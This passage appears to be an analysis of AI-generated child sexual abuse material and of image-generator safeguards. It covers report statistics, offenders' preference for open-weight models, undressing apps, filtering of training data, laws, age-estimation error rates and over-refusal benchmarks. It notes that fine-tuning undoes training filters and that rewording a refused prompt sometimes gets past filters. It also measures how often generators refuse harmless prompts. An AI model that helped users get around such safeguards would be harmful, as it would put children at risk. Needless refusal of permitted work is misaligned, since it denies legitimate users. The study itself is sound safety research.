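| Some link to AI, but too little detail to classify | More than 133,000 |

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, explains how the public came to misunderstand the number of AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies file these reports on a form with one checkbox marked "Generative AI", which they tick for many reasons. They ticked it 485,000 times in the first half of 2025, and The New York Times presented that total as a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon filed 380,000 of those reports after scanning the data it uses to train models. Only about one report in 200 clearly concerns a user who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM.

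In January 2026, Bloomberg established that none of the 380,000 reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's software had matched files in the company's AI training data to a database of known abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set the software to match too readily, which produced many false positives. Pfefferkorn, who studies online safety at Stanford, noted that the press release for a Senate bill had meanwhile cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

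The remaining reports still describe a serious problem. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, about 14 times as many as the reporting companies had labelled. NCMEC also identified more than 275 children whom offenders had directly victimised with AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

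CyberTipline reports of attempts to generate child sexual abuse material outnumber reports of users generating or possessing it by about four to one. Safeguards may be stopping most attempts, or companies may be recording attempts on their own services without seeing what happens elsewhere. Abuse of an open-weight model on a laptop isn't automatically reported, so the CyberTipline mostly reflects abuse of hosted products.

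### Which tools people used

Neither organisation publishes a breakdown of AI-generated CSAM by the program that made it. Analysts often can't tell, because a finished file may carry no trace of the software. The best evidence comes from what offenders tell one another. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) concludes that open-source (roughly, open-weight) models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders. Some dark web forums ban members who try to use models hosted by companies, for fear that a company could keep records of their activity and identify them.

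Forum users' avoidance of ChatGPT and Gemini is the best evidence for the critics, but it doesn't quite show displacement. People who already avoid these products are unaffected by how strict their rules are, and a ban could reduce only the abuse that would otherwise happen in them. The reasons users give also suggest that monitoring by companies deters people, so the avoidance may partly result from safeguards rather than show that they are useless.

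Grok provides a partial test because it was, for a time, a mainstream product with weak safeguards. *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that users of one dark web forum said criminal images of girls had been made with Grok, and that the foundation's analysts found such images that appeared to come from it. So although some of these communities forbid company-run tools, others will apparently use one if its safeguards allow them to make these images.

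Confirmed abuse videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, the year capable open video models became widely available. If the models caused even part of the rise, then access matters, as defenders of blocking argue. But because these were open models, critics are right that a ban in a commercial product would not have stopped it.

The foundation also cites an estimate that open models trail the best commercial ones by several months, and experts expect the gap to narrow. A restriction in the leading products can therefore delay abusers' access to the newest abilities, but not block it permanently. That delay could protect children whom someone would otherwise have targeted in those months.

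### Teenagers and undressing apps

Schools have produced many of the clearest cases of casual abuse. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used an undressing app on social media photos of more than 30 girls, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). In South Korea the following year, sexual deepfakes affected more than 200 schools and universities, and teenagers made up over 80% of the people police arrested. These offenders generally knew their victims and needed little skill.

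Surveys disagree wildly about how common this is.

| Survey | What teenagers or young people said they had made | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, January 2025 | A fake nude with an undressing tool | 55% |
| Common Sense Media, autumn 2025 | AI sexual content of any kind, including of fictional characters | 8% |
| Thorn, published 2025 | A deepfake nude | 2% |

The highest figure, 55%, comes from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), which surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. It is the share who had used an AI tool to make a sexualized image from a picture of themselves. In the same survey, 36% said that someone had made such an image of them without their consent.

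Common Sense Media's question was broader and should have produced a higher number, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. Recruitment is a more likely cause. Steel had to ask parents first, and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed. Parents who had already dealt with such an incident may have been more willing to consent. In the extreme case where none of the other parents' children had ever used an undressing tool, the true share would be about 6%. The panel's reliability is also in doubt, because another 264 of the children who agreed to take part were outside the age range.

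Common Sense Media's survey of 1,314 teenagers is probably the better guide to how many have made this material. Even 8% would be about two pupils in a class of 25, though some of them will have made only images of cartoon characters. Among teenagers who had made AI sexual content or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew.

Teenagers in Steel's survey reported significantly more contact with images from undressing tools than from general image generators. This difference is somewhat more trustworthy than either figure alone, because a flaw in recruitment would inflate both. It suggests that a ban in general-purpose products would have missed much of the abuse among teenagers in early 2025. The survey predates Grok's editor, so a survey today might find a different balance.

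A 17-year-old boy told Common Sense Media in an interview that people can make these images with "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Most of the young people who admitted making deepfake nudes had learned about the tools from app stores, search engines or social media, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. If that is right, Apple, Google and the social networks can restrict access to undressing apps by removing them and refusing their advertisements, without changing any image model. This would put obstacles in front of impulsive teenagers and have almost no effect on someone editing a birthday photo.

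### Removing images before training

Unlike filters on a company's server, restrictions built in during training stay in every copy of a model. Developers became much more interested in them after December 2023, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries for suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, a public index of nearly six billion captioned images. Developers had used parts of the index to train versions of the open model Stable Diffusion. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the entries as CSAM. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people could still download and run models trained on the old version.

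Finding and deleting known CSAM is the least controversial form of filtering, since nobody has a legitimate use for it in an image generator. Amazon tried to do this by scanning its training data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it wasn't aware of its models ever generating such material. But Amazon refused to disclose where the files came from, which made its reports useless to investigators, so the scans protected its own models without helping the children in the pictures.

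Deleting abuse images from training data isn't enough, because image models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and legal adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. To address this, Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human published safety principles in 2024 that recommend keeping depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in training data. Amazon and other large AI companies have adopted the principles.

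A developer can follow that advice by removing either kind of picture. Removing sexual content resembles a content rule and mainly affects users who want nudity for art, medicine or pornography. Removing pictures of children is a blanket restriction applied at the training stage, and it would leave the adult material in place.

Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the second option, filtering children out of training data, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*. They couldn't lawfully or ethically test it on abuse images, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They found that current detection software could not remove every child from a large dataset, and that a model could still produce a child wearing glasses when only a small share of the children remained in the data. They concluded that filtering gave limited protection to models that stay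 on a company's servers and none to open-weight models, because users can train those further. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing things related to children.

The result suggests that removing children from the training data won't solve the problem of open models. This is a single study that used images of children in glasses as a proxy, and those may be easier to produce than abuse images. But it agrees with the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders adapt open models and share the results. Filtering out sexual content has the same weakness, since users can add it back. Developers who release open models can still make abuse harder for people who won't go to that trouble, and they sacrifice the least by removing pornography from the training data while keeping images of children.

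### Laws that reach beyond one product

A company's rule applies only to its own product, but a law can also cover undressing apps and image models run on home computers. Several such laws have taken effect since 2025.

| Law | In force | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Criminal offences from May 19, 2025; platforms' duties from May 19, 2026 | Publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones |
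| British offence of creating intimate images | February 2026 | Making such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make it |
| British offences on CSAM image generators | Due on June 29, 2026 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for producing CSAM |
| EU ban on certain AI systems | Early December 2026 | Systems that create CSAM, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent |

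The American law concerns what happens after someone has made the image. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but a man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and shows nobody hasn't broken it. The British offence covers making the image, whichever tool he used. South Korea goes further by criminalising possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes.

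American law already covered much AI-generated sexual material depicting children. Prosecutors can use the federal CSAM laws if an image shows a real child, and obscenity law if the child is invented. The Internet Watch Foundation notes one gap, because a federal district court held that the Constitution may protect private possession of wholly AI-generated material, though not its production.

Britain's new offences address displacement most directly, because they apply to the models that offenders adapt and share. The government introduced them in its Crime and Policing Bill, and YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) gave June 29 as the date they were due to take effect. By October, bdnews24 was describing it as illegal to adapt or distribute a model designed to generate abuse material. A general-purpose open model is not designed for abuse, even if someone could misuse it, so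 the law makes specialised models riskier to own but leaves the general-purpose models they are adapted from freely available. Police also have to find the model file, which may never leave a suspect's computer.

The government's measures also include a ban on undressing tools. An undressing app needs customers, advertisements and a way to take payments, all of which leave traces, so it should be easier to shut down than a private copy of a model. Operators can move abroad, but with each move they lose some of the impulsive users their business depends on.

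The EU's new ban covers AI systems, but the Internet Watch Foundation says AI-generated CSAM itself is still not illegal in every member state. A proposed directive would make producing or sharing it a crime throughout the EU, and would also cover models built to make it. Negotiations were still under way in March 2026, and the foundation was urging the EU to act again in October.

These laws prohibit particular kinds of content, and most of them also depend on consent. None forbids drawing children, celebrities or people in general. A provider that draws children at birthday parties but reliably refuses to make sexual images of children complies with all of these laws.

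A provider whose model produces a sexual image of a child may face prosecutors, regulators and lawsuits, but no law penalises it for refusing a harmless request. The STOP CSAM Act, a bill that senators reintroduced in May 2025, would increase this imbalance by allowing fines of up to $1 million per incident, or $5 million if a child is harmed. The bill concerns providers that host, store or promote CSAM, so it would not punish every failed filter. If a company expected a $1 million penalty for each abusive edit of a child's photo and earned one cent from each harmless edit, it would lose money unless fewer than about one edit in 100 million were abusive. Few companies could guarantee that rate, so the obvious response would be to ban edits of children's photos.

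Lawmakers can reduce the pressure on companies to adopt blanket bans by letting them test whether a narrower rule works. American law prevents such tests when they would involve CSAM. Britain has moved to let designated bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, test models lawfully. A company whose filter had passed such a test would have less need for a blanket ban and a better defence if something went wrong. However, the foundation points out that companies have no legal duty to test for safety before release or to share the results.

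The laws can deter only people who know about them. One in five of the teenagers in Thorn's survey thought it was legal to make a deepfake nude of someone else, including another minor. An image generator's refusal may deter these teenagers more than the law does.

### How much displacement it takes to defeat a ban

The inequality that this account has used to weigh a ban assumed that nobody goes elsewhere. Displacement is easy to add. Let *d* be the share of blocked abusive images that users then make with another tool, and *s* the share of blocked harmless images that users also make elsewhere. With *p*, *H* and *B* as before, the ban does more good than harm when

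*p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) × *B*.

Honest users can switch products as well as abusers, though critics usually mention only the abusers. A parent whom one company refuses can go to a competitor and get the picture a few minutes later. If both groups switch at the same rate, the ban's benefits and harms shrink by the same proportion, so displacement doesn't change whether the ban is justified. It weakens the case for a ban only to the extent that abusers are more willing to switch than honest users.

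The next table shows how many times greater the harm of an abusive image must be than the benefit of a harmless one for blocking to be worthwhile. It uses the earlier illustrations for Sora's filtered uploads and for Grok in January, with invented displacement rates.

| Abusive images made elsewhere | Harmless images made elsewhere | Threshold for Sora | Threshold for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62,500 | 14 |
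| 50% | 50% | 62,500 | 14 |
| 90% | None | 625,000 | 144 |
| 90% | 50% | 312,500 | 72 |
| 20% | 50% | 39,000 | 9 |

Even if 90% of abusers move to another product and no honest user does, the threshold for Grok stays low enough that most people would still prefer a ban to the few checks Grok had at the time. Displacement matters much more for a product like Sora, whose content filters already stopped most abuse, because it can settle a decision that would otherwise be close.

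The effect of a ban also depends on how many companies adopt it. When only one company bans edits of children's photos, both honest users and abusers can easily switch to another product. If every major company banned them, parents would have no convenient alternative, but determined abusers could still use open models and undressing apps. An industry-wide ban would therefore prevent more impulsive abuse than a single company's ban, but also far more harmless uses.

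Abusers can move to another tool whether they are refused by a content filter or a ban, so the choice between the two depends on how much abuse only the ban would stop. For sexual images, this is abuse by people who would otherwise have got past the filter, often after repeated attempts. People that persistent are also the most likely to find another tool. A ban therefore probably prevents fewer additional sexual images than the filter's error rate suggests.

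Displacement may be a weaker objection to a blanket ban when the abuse looks harmless. Content rules don't stop a man who wants a picture of his former partner in a bar, so he has not had to be persistent. A ban on editing photos of people would be his first obstacle, and he might well give up. Undressing apps would not help him much, although he could still find another photo editor.

Moving abuse elsewhere can also make it harder to detect. A company that hosts its own model can report a user who tries to make CSAM, and NCMEC received more than 30,000 reports of such attempts in 2025. If the user switches to an open model, nobody reports the attempt. But a company can still report requests it refuses, so the loss of detection is a reason to report attempts, not to fulfill them.

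### Data that would measure it

Researchers could test for displacement by studying restrictions that varied by time and place, such as the temporary blocks on Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. If visits to undressing apps rose in those countries during the blocks, but not in similar countries that kept Grok, that would be evidence that abuse moved elsewhere. The comparison would need traffic figures from app stores, search engines or network operators. It would also have to account for the publicity, which may have sent curious people to such apps everywhere.

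Companies hold better evidence, and a provider that introduces or lifts a ban could publish how many abusive attempts it recorded before and after, and how many of the refused accounts tried again. It could also apply a restriction to a random half of users, if the other half kept safeguards strong enough to make the comparison ethical. This experiment would measure how many people give up within that product, but not how many move to another.

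Victims' reports would show whether a ban had achieved its aim of reducing total abuse. Report Remove and NCMEC could record which tool made an image whenever the victim, the police or a watermark can identify it. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to replace its single checkbox with separate options for training data, attempts and finished images. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of modernising the system over several years, but that its reports would only ever be as good as the information companies chose to include.

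## How reliably software can tell a child from an adult

A restriction on depicting minors applies only to pictures that a provider's software recognises as showing minors. OpenAI's 2025 ban on editing children's photos required the software to judge whether each uploaded photo of a person showed a child. Content rules that are stricter about minors require the same judgement.

A provider can avoid judging age only by treating all ages alike, for example by refusing to draw anyone or by refusing sexual images of everyone. The second policy would cover the gravest harm, sexual images of children. But it would not help enforce other rules that protect only minors, such as OpenAI's prohibition on shaming them for their bodies. It also would not suit a company that wanted to allow nudity of fictional adults, as Musk did for Grok.

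### From a face to a decision

Developers build an age estimator by training a neural network to predict age from photos of people whose ages they know. Most estimators use the face. Kuprashevich and Tolstykh got better results by adding the body, according to *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026). Including the body should also help when a face is small or turned away.

Some age estimators output a number, such as 19.3 years, and the provider picks a threshold that turns the number into a decision. Others directly output a class, such as "adult" or "child". The largest public test of this software comes from NIST, the US standards agency. In NIST's report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) found that purpose-built yes-or-no classifiers did no better than a numerical estimate with a threshold.

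The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the estimates miss. For *N* photos, where âₖ is the estimated age and aₖ the true age of the person in photo *k*,

MAE = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ |âₖ − aₖ|.

An MAE of two years could mean that every estimate is two years off, or that nine estimates in ten are exact and the tenth is off by 20 years. The second estimator would be much more dangerous in a filter because it would sometimes mistake a young child for an adult. Hanaoka and colleagues found that, on photos taken in immigration offices, algorithms from the companies ROC and Neurotechnology both had an MAE of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24. But ROC's algorithm judged 6.8% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, while Neurotechnology's did so for 16.9%.

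Since estimates near 18 are unreliable, a provider can add a buffer and treat anyone who looks under 25 as possibly under 18. Shops that sell alcohol do the same when they ask young-looking customers for identification. The next table shows how different buffers would perform with an Idemia algorithm that was among the best in the August 2025 update of the evaluation. The figure for minors is an average across ages 13 to 17, with more weight on the older ages, and the figure for adults is an average across ages 18 to 71, with equal weight on each age. The last column shows the calculated results for an estimator that made no errors.

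| Treated as possibly a minor if estimated under | Minors who pass as adults | Adults treated as possible minors | Same, with a perfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| 31 | Under 0.1% | 25.1% | 24.1% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so the buffer accounts for almost all the adults treated as possible minors, and the software's mistakes account for very few. The buffer mainly affects young adults. With a buffer at 25, Idemia's algorithm would treat 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds as possible minors. The 14% average would be too low for an image generator whose users mostly upload photos of themselves and their friends in their early twenties.

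A shop can check a customer's age on a driving licence, but an image generator can't check the ID of the person in an uploaded photo. Verifying the user's age doesn't solve this, because the photo may show somebody else. An age buffer that briefly delays a customer at a till can therefore cause an image generator to refuse a request outright.

### Errors by age, sex and region of birth

By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had tested 33 age-estimation algorithms for NIST's evaluation, using photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. No algorithm was best at everything. On the immigration office photos, the mean absolute error in estimated age for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years, depending on the algorithm.

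Software judges the ages of small children much more accurately than those of adults. On visa photos from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Software can therefore easily tell a toddler from an adult, but it has more difficulty around 18, where most laws and company policies draw the line. When set to pass only people it estimated to be at least 25, Idemia's algorithm passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds.

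Hanaoka and colleagues call a minor who passes as an adult a "false positive" because their software checks for adults. In a filter that looks for children, the same person is a missed child. With an age threshold of 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms missed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys.

Region of birth, which the evaluation uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity, can make a larger difference. One Innovatrics algorithm had a low overall error but judged 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with about 2% of boys the same age born there and 1.4% of girls the same age born in East Asia. A provider that relied on it would protect East African girls less than the algorithm's overall accuracy suggests.

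Developers have since reduced some of these gaps. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that Innovatrics had reduced its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years with a newer algorithm. It also reported that a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest rate of minors passing a threshold of 25, at 1.7%. That is higher than Idemia's 0.3% in the table above, but the two figures are probably based on different photos or weights, so they don't show that the software has got worse.

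Less is known about which adults the software mistakes for minors, except that they are mostly young. Biometric Update reports that an Entrust algorithm wrongly failed 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women, but doesn't give the age threshold. This fits the pattern among minors, since software that overestimates girls' ages should less often mistake women for minors. But this is only one algorithm, and Hanaoka and colleagues' summary of errors on adults combines both sexes and all regions, so a provider can't assume that its own classifier makes the same mistakes.

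Estimates also vary between photos of the same person. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait almost every day since 2000, and Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 of them. The estimate changed by about one to three years, on average, from one photo to the next, depending on the algorithm. In another test, talking, smiling and taking off a pair of glasses all changed the estimates of one man's age within one minute of video. A 19-year-old whose photo is refused might therefore succeed with another from the same evening, but a user with several photos of a 16-year-old classmate might also find one that the software accepts.

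NIST's error rates are probably lower than a provider would get with the same software on its users' uploads. People upload much messier pictures than the ones NIST used, such as a group at a party or a face half hidden by hair. Even among official photos, the algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office photos of the same people.

### What OpenAI's classifier got wrong in 2025

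In March 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of the classifier behind its ban on editing children's photos. The test used nearly 4,000 images, about half of which were photorealistic pictures of people.

| Label | Images of this kind | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |

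OpenAI tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child" so that it would miss few children. It recognised 97% of them, but the tuning also meant that it failed to label 22.4% of the adults, or 206 people, as adults. OpenAI described its classifiers as "highly accurate", which is fair for children but overstates their accuracy for adults.

The 22.4% is an upper limit on the share of adults misread as children, because the classifier may have labelled some of those 206 as "no photorealistic person". The last row of the table shows that it overlooked only about 1% of all photorealistic people, or at most around 30 after allowing for rounding. It therefore labelled at least 175 adults as "child", so the true share is between about 19% and 22.4%.

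Children made up more than half of the photorealistic people in the test, but they are probably much rarer among real uploads. The next table applies OpenAI's error rates to 100,000 photos of people, using the upper limit for adults. The first share of children in the table is close to the share in the test, and the others are invented.

| Share of photos showing a child | Children's photos flagged | Adults' photos flagged, at most | Precision |
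|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53,350 | 10,080 | 84% |
| 20% | 19,400 | 17,920 | 52% |
| 5% | 4,850 | 21,280 | 19% |
| 1% | 970 | 22,176 | 4% |

If 5% of the photos show children, the classifier correctly flags 4,850 of them but may also flag 21,280 photos of adults, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only about 19%. Using the lower figure for adults misread as children, also 19%, raises precision only to about 21%. An individual adult's chance of a mistaken refusal is roughly one in five in every row, but precision changes. When it is 19%, it would be foolish for the provider to suspend or report users based on the label alone.

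The harm these errors do depends on the rule. A ban on editing children's photos blocks every edit to a photo of an adult misread as a child. Under a content rule, the label matters only for edits allowed for adults but not for children, such as adding a glass of beer. If one edit in 50 is of that kind, the same classifier would wrongly block about 426 of the adults' edits instead of 21,280.

Defenders of the ban can fairly reply that it adds a second barrier. An abusive edit of a child's photo would succeed only if the age classifier missed the child and the content filter missed the abuse. If the two checks failed independently, a ban with 97% recall would stop 97% of the abusive edits that the content filter alone would let through. The real gain is probably smaller, since an abuser can try several photos and older teenagers are the easiest to miss. Still, a provider that drops the ban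 because it wrongly blocks some photos of adults loses that extra protection, so it should be confident that its content filter is enough on its own.

### Newer classifiers and models that recognise celebrities

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier on November 16, 2026. It detects CSAM rather than estimating age, so its results don't replace the 2025 figures, but they do suggest that such software has improved. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would make each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

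Early users of the classifier reported results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously uncatalogued CSAM. At invideo AI, a video generator, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies may have used different thresholds, and invideo AI reported bans rather than confirmed CSAM. The results could also differ because abuse is more common on one service than on the other, as in the table above.

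Published error rates are rare in this field. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed OpenAI's release of evaluation details with its new classifier in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, because platforms had long relied on a few opaque products to find new CSAM. Tech Policy Press had earlier counted fewer than five such products and argued that their makers had little incentive to publish a rigorous analysis. Outsiders usually have to rely on the provider's own claims about how often an image generator mistakes adults for children.

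Some providers may use a general vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, instead of a specialised estimator to judge how old someone looks. Researchers have only recently begun to test this approach properly. *VLAgeBench* (2026) aimed to provide the first systematic benchmark, but it tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision, which newer models have long since surpassed.

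*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* found that vision-language models judge age partly by recognising who the person is. A model that recognises a film star can draw on what it learned about the star in training, but it can't do this for a schoolgirl it has never seen. Better scores could hide this problem, and the paper warns that current benchmarks give "a false sense of security". A provider should therefore test such a model on photos of people who aren't famous, since they are the people an upload rule mainly protects.

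### Generated people have no true age

When a user asks for "a woman reading on a train", the woman in the picture has an apparent age, the age she looks, but no date of birth. Viewers may disagree about how old she looks. If the user asks for a woman of 22, she also has a stated age, but she may not look 22.

For *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) wrote 12,960 prompts for selfies of people aged 10 to 78, covering 212 nationalities, and gave each prompt to three image models. They then ran two age estimators on the images and treated the age in the prompt as the correct answer. The estimates differed from the prompted age by an average of 2.99 to 5.26 years (mean absolute error), depending on the image model and the estimator.

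Stable Diffusion 3.5 matched the requested age more closely than Flux did when prompts specified people aged 10 to 19. Ages estimated by JAM differed from the requested ages by an average of 1.92 years for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.80 years for Flux. For people in their twenties, the correlation between requested and estimated ages was only 0.38 for Flux, so prompts for a 21-year-old and a 28-year-old might produce much the same face.

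The errors also varied with the sex and nationality in the prompt. On average, JAM estimated that women generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 were 1.1 years younger than requested, and men about three months younger. For a third model, Epic Realism, it estimated that people from Asian countries were 2.62 years younger than requested. If that average applied at every age, the software would typically estimate that a requested 20-year-old from Asia was about 17, and a filter would block the image even though the user had asked for an adult.

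The experiment can't establish whether the image model or the estimator was at fault. If the prompt specifies an age of 22 and the estimator returns 17, the image model may have drawn a teenager, or the estimator may have misread an adult. Novikov and colleagues note that JAM's estimates are more consistent on photos of real people, which suggests that the generated faces caused at least some of the mismatch. Asking people to judge ages in the same pictures would help separate the two sources of error. The three image models are also old, and newer ones may follow a stated age more closely.

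Image models draw young adults more than any other age group. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues used eight models to generate 56,000 faces from prompts that gave no age. In six of the models, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be between 20 and 39. Many requests that have nothing to do with age will therefore produce someone who looks not much older than 18.

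Wei and colleagues used the age classifier FairFace, which put an average of 73% of real faces in the right age band across three sets of photos. On generated faces, they found that most of its errors were between neighbouring bands. These errors did little harm to their study because they tend to cancel out over thousands of faces. But a filter classifies each picture separately, so its errors don't cancel out, and the most important one to avoid is confusing the neighbouring bands of 10 to 19 and 20 to 39.

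### When the stated age and the picture disagree

A user might request a picture of a 23-year-old woman in lingerie and get one of someone who looks 14. If the provider checked only the age in the prompt, users could obtain sexual images of apparent children by typing an adult age. Checking only the picture is also inadequate, because a user could request a sexual image of a 15-year-old and get a face that passes for 20. For sexual content, the safest policy is to refuse if either the stated or the apparent age is under 18.

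That policy will refuse more pictures of adults, as any added check does. But a provider can redraw an invented person to look older, which it can't do with a photo of a real person without misrepresenting them. If a harmless picture of "a young lawyer having a glass of wine" comes out looking 16, the system can redraw her to look 30, and the user still gets a picture of a lawyer. Mistakes about age should therefore inconvenience honest users less when they generate people than when they upload photos, as long as the provider redraws the picture instead of refusing.

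The age of drawn characters is harder to judge, because the features that an estimator learns from photos may not indicate the same age in a drawing. Many cartoon styles give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth skin. Wei and colleagues' study left out cartoon-style pictures because its face detector failed to find faces in them.

OpenAI's 2025 classifier was supposed to put drawings in the "no photorealistic person" class, but it didn't always do so. Its precision of 0.905 for photorealistic people implies that it mistook about 210 of the other images, roughly one in nine, for photorealistic people. The figures for children imply about 270 wrong "child" labels, and only 206 of those were adults. More than 50 must therefore have been non-photorealistic images, and a user who uploaded one could have been refused an edit under a rule that wasn't meant to cover it.

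OpenAI's newer CSAM classifier seems to handle abusive drawings fairly well. Newsroom America reports that SafetyKit, an early partner, found the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many acceptable drawings of adults the classifier would also flag.

A fictional character who looks like a child can be any age in the story. A user might say that a character with a child's face and body is a 300-year-old vampire. That doesn't change what the picture shows, so a provider that prohibits sexual images of children has good reason to judge by appearance. It will then also refuse some sexual drawings of characters whom the artist meant as adults. A character's age seldom matters in nonsexual drawings, such as the cartoons of children that Sora accepted.

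## What the restrictions block by mistake, and whom they leave out

Suppose a school nurse writing a leaflet about eczema asks an image generator for a picture of a girl with a rash on the inside of her elbow, and it refuses. If the provider allows such pictures but its filter mistook the bare skin for nudity, that is over-refusal, and a better filter would fix it. If the provider forbids all pictures of children, a better filter would only enforce the rule more reliably.

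Users who complain on vendors' forums often can't tell which of the two happened to them. FlexAce learned only from an employee's reply that Adobe had refused the balloon animation on purpose. Such posts illustrate both problems but can't show how common either is, since people who get the picture they wanted have little reason to post.

### Harmless prompts that generators refused

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark of over-refusal in image generators. The researchers started with harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into requests for pictures. For two of the nine categories, violence and discrimination, Gemini wrote new prompts. One was for a picture of a Buddhist monk who tries to walk through a brick wall and leaves a chalk outline of his body on it. Gemini then removed any prompts that had become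 harmful. People checked a sample of its decisions and found that, in every category, more than 92% of the prompts it had passed were harmless. The researchers then kept only the prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused.

This produced 4,600 harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on a sample of them and on harmful versions of the same prompts. The table shows how often each system refused prompts in the two categories closest to the rules about people.

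| System | Privacy of individuals: harmless | Privacy of individuals: harmful | Sexual content: harmless | Sexual content: harmful | All nine categories: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 88% | 93% | 36.5% | 100% | 51.7% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 7.5% | 55% | 34% | 98.5% | 18.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 36% | 58.5% | 68% | 100% | 29.1% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 14.5% | 10% | 62% | 99.5% | 35.9% |
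| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2% |

The researchers chose prompts that models were likely to refuse, so an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals. Comparing harmless with harmful prompts is more informative. Through ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused nearly as many harmless privacy prompts as harmful ones, so it was in effect blocking the subject. Through the API, the same model refused harmful privacy prompts about seven times as often as harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. FLUX1.1 Pro refused a slightly larger share of harmless privacy prompts than of harmful ones.

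Across the systems and categories, safer responses to harmful prompts generally went with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This supports defenders of strict rules who say that greater safety means refusing more harmless prompts, but DALL·E 3's two versions suggest that the size of this tradeoff can vary a great deal. On privacy, the ChatGPT version refused 38 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the API version did, and 80 points more of the harmless ones.

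The benchmark also doesn't fully separate mistaken refusals from intended ones, because it applies one standard of harmlessness to every company, regardless of each company's policy. Some of ChatGPT's refusals may therefore have been correct applications of OpenAI's ban on named public figures.

Users can reword a refused prompt, but they may not get the picture they wanted. When Gemini rewrote the harmless prompts about sexual content, ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 36.5% to 7%, but only about two-thirds of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Imagen 3 still refused about half of them.

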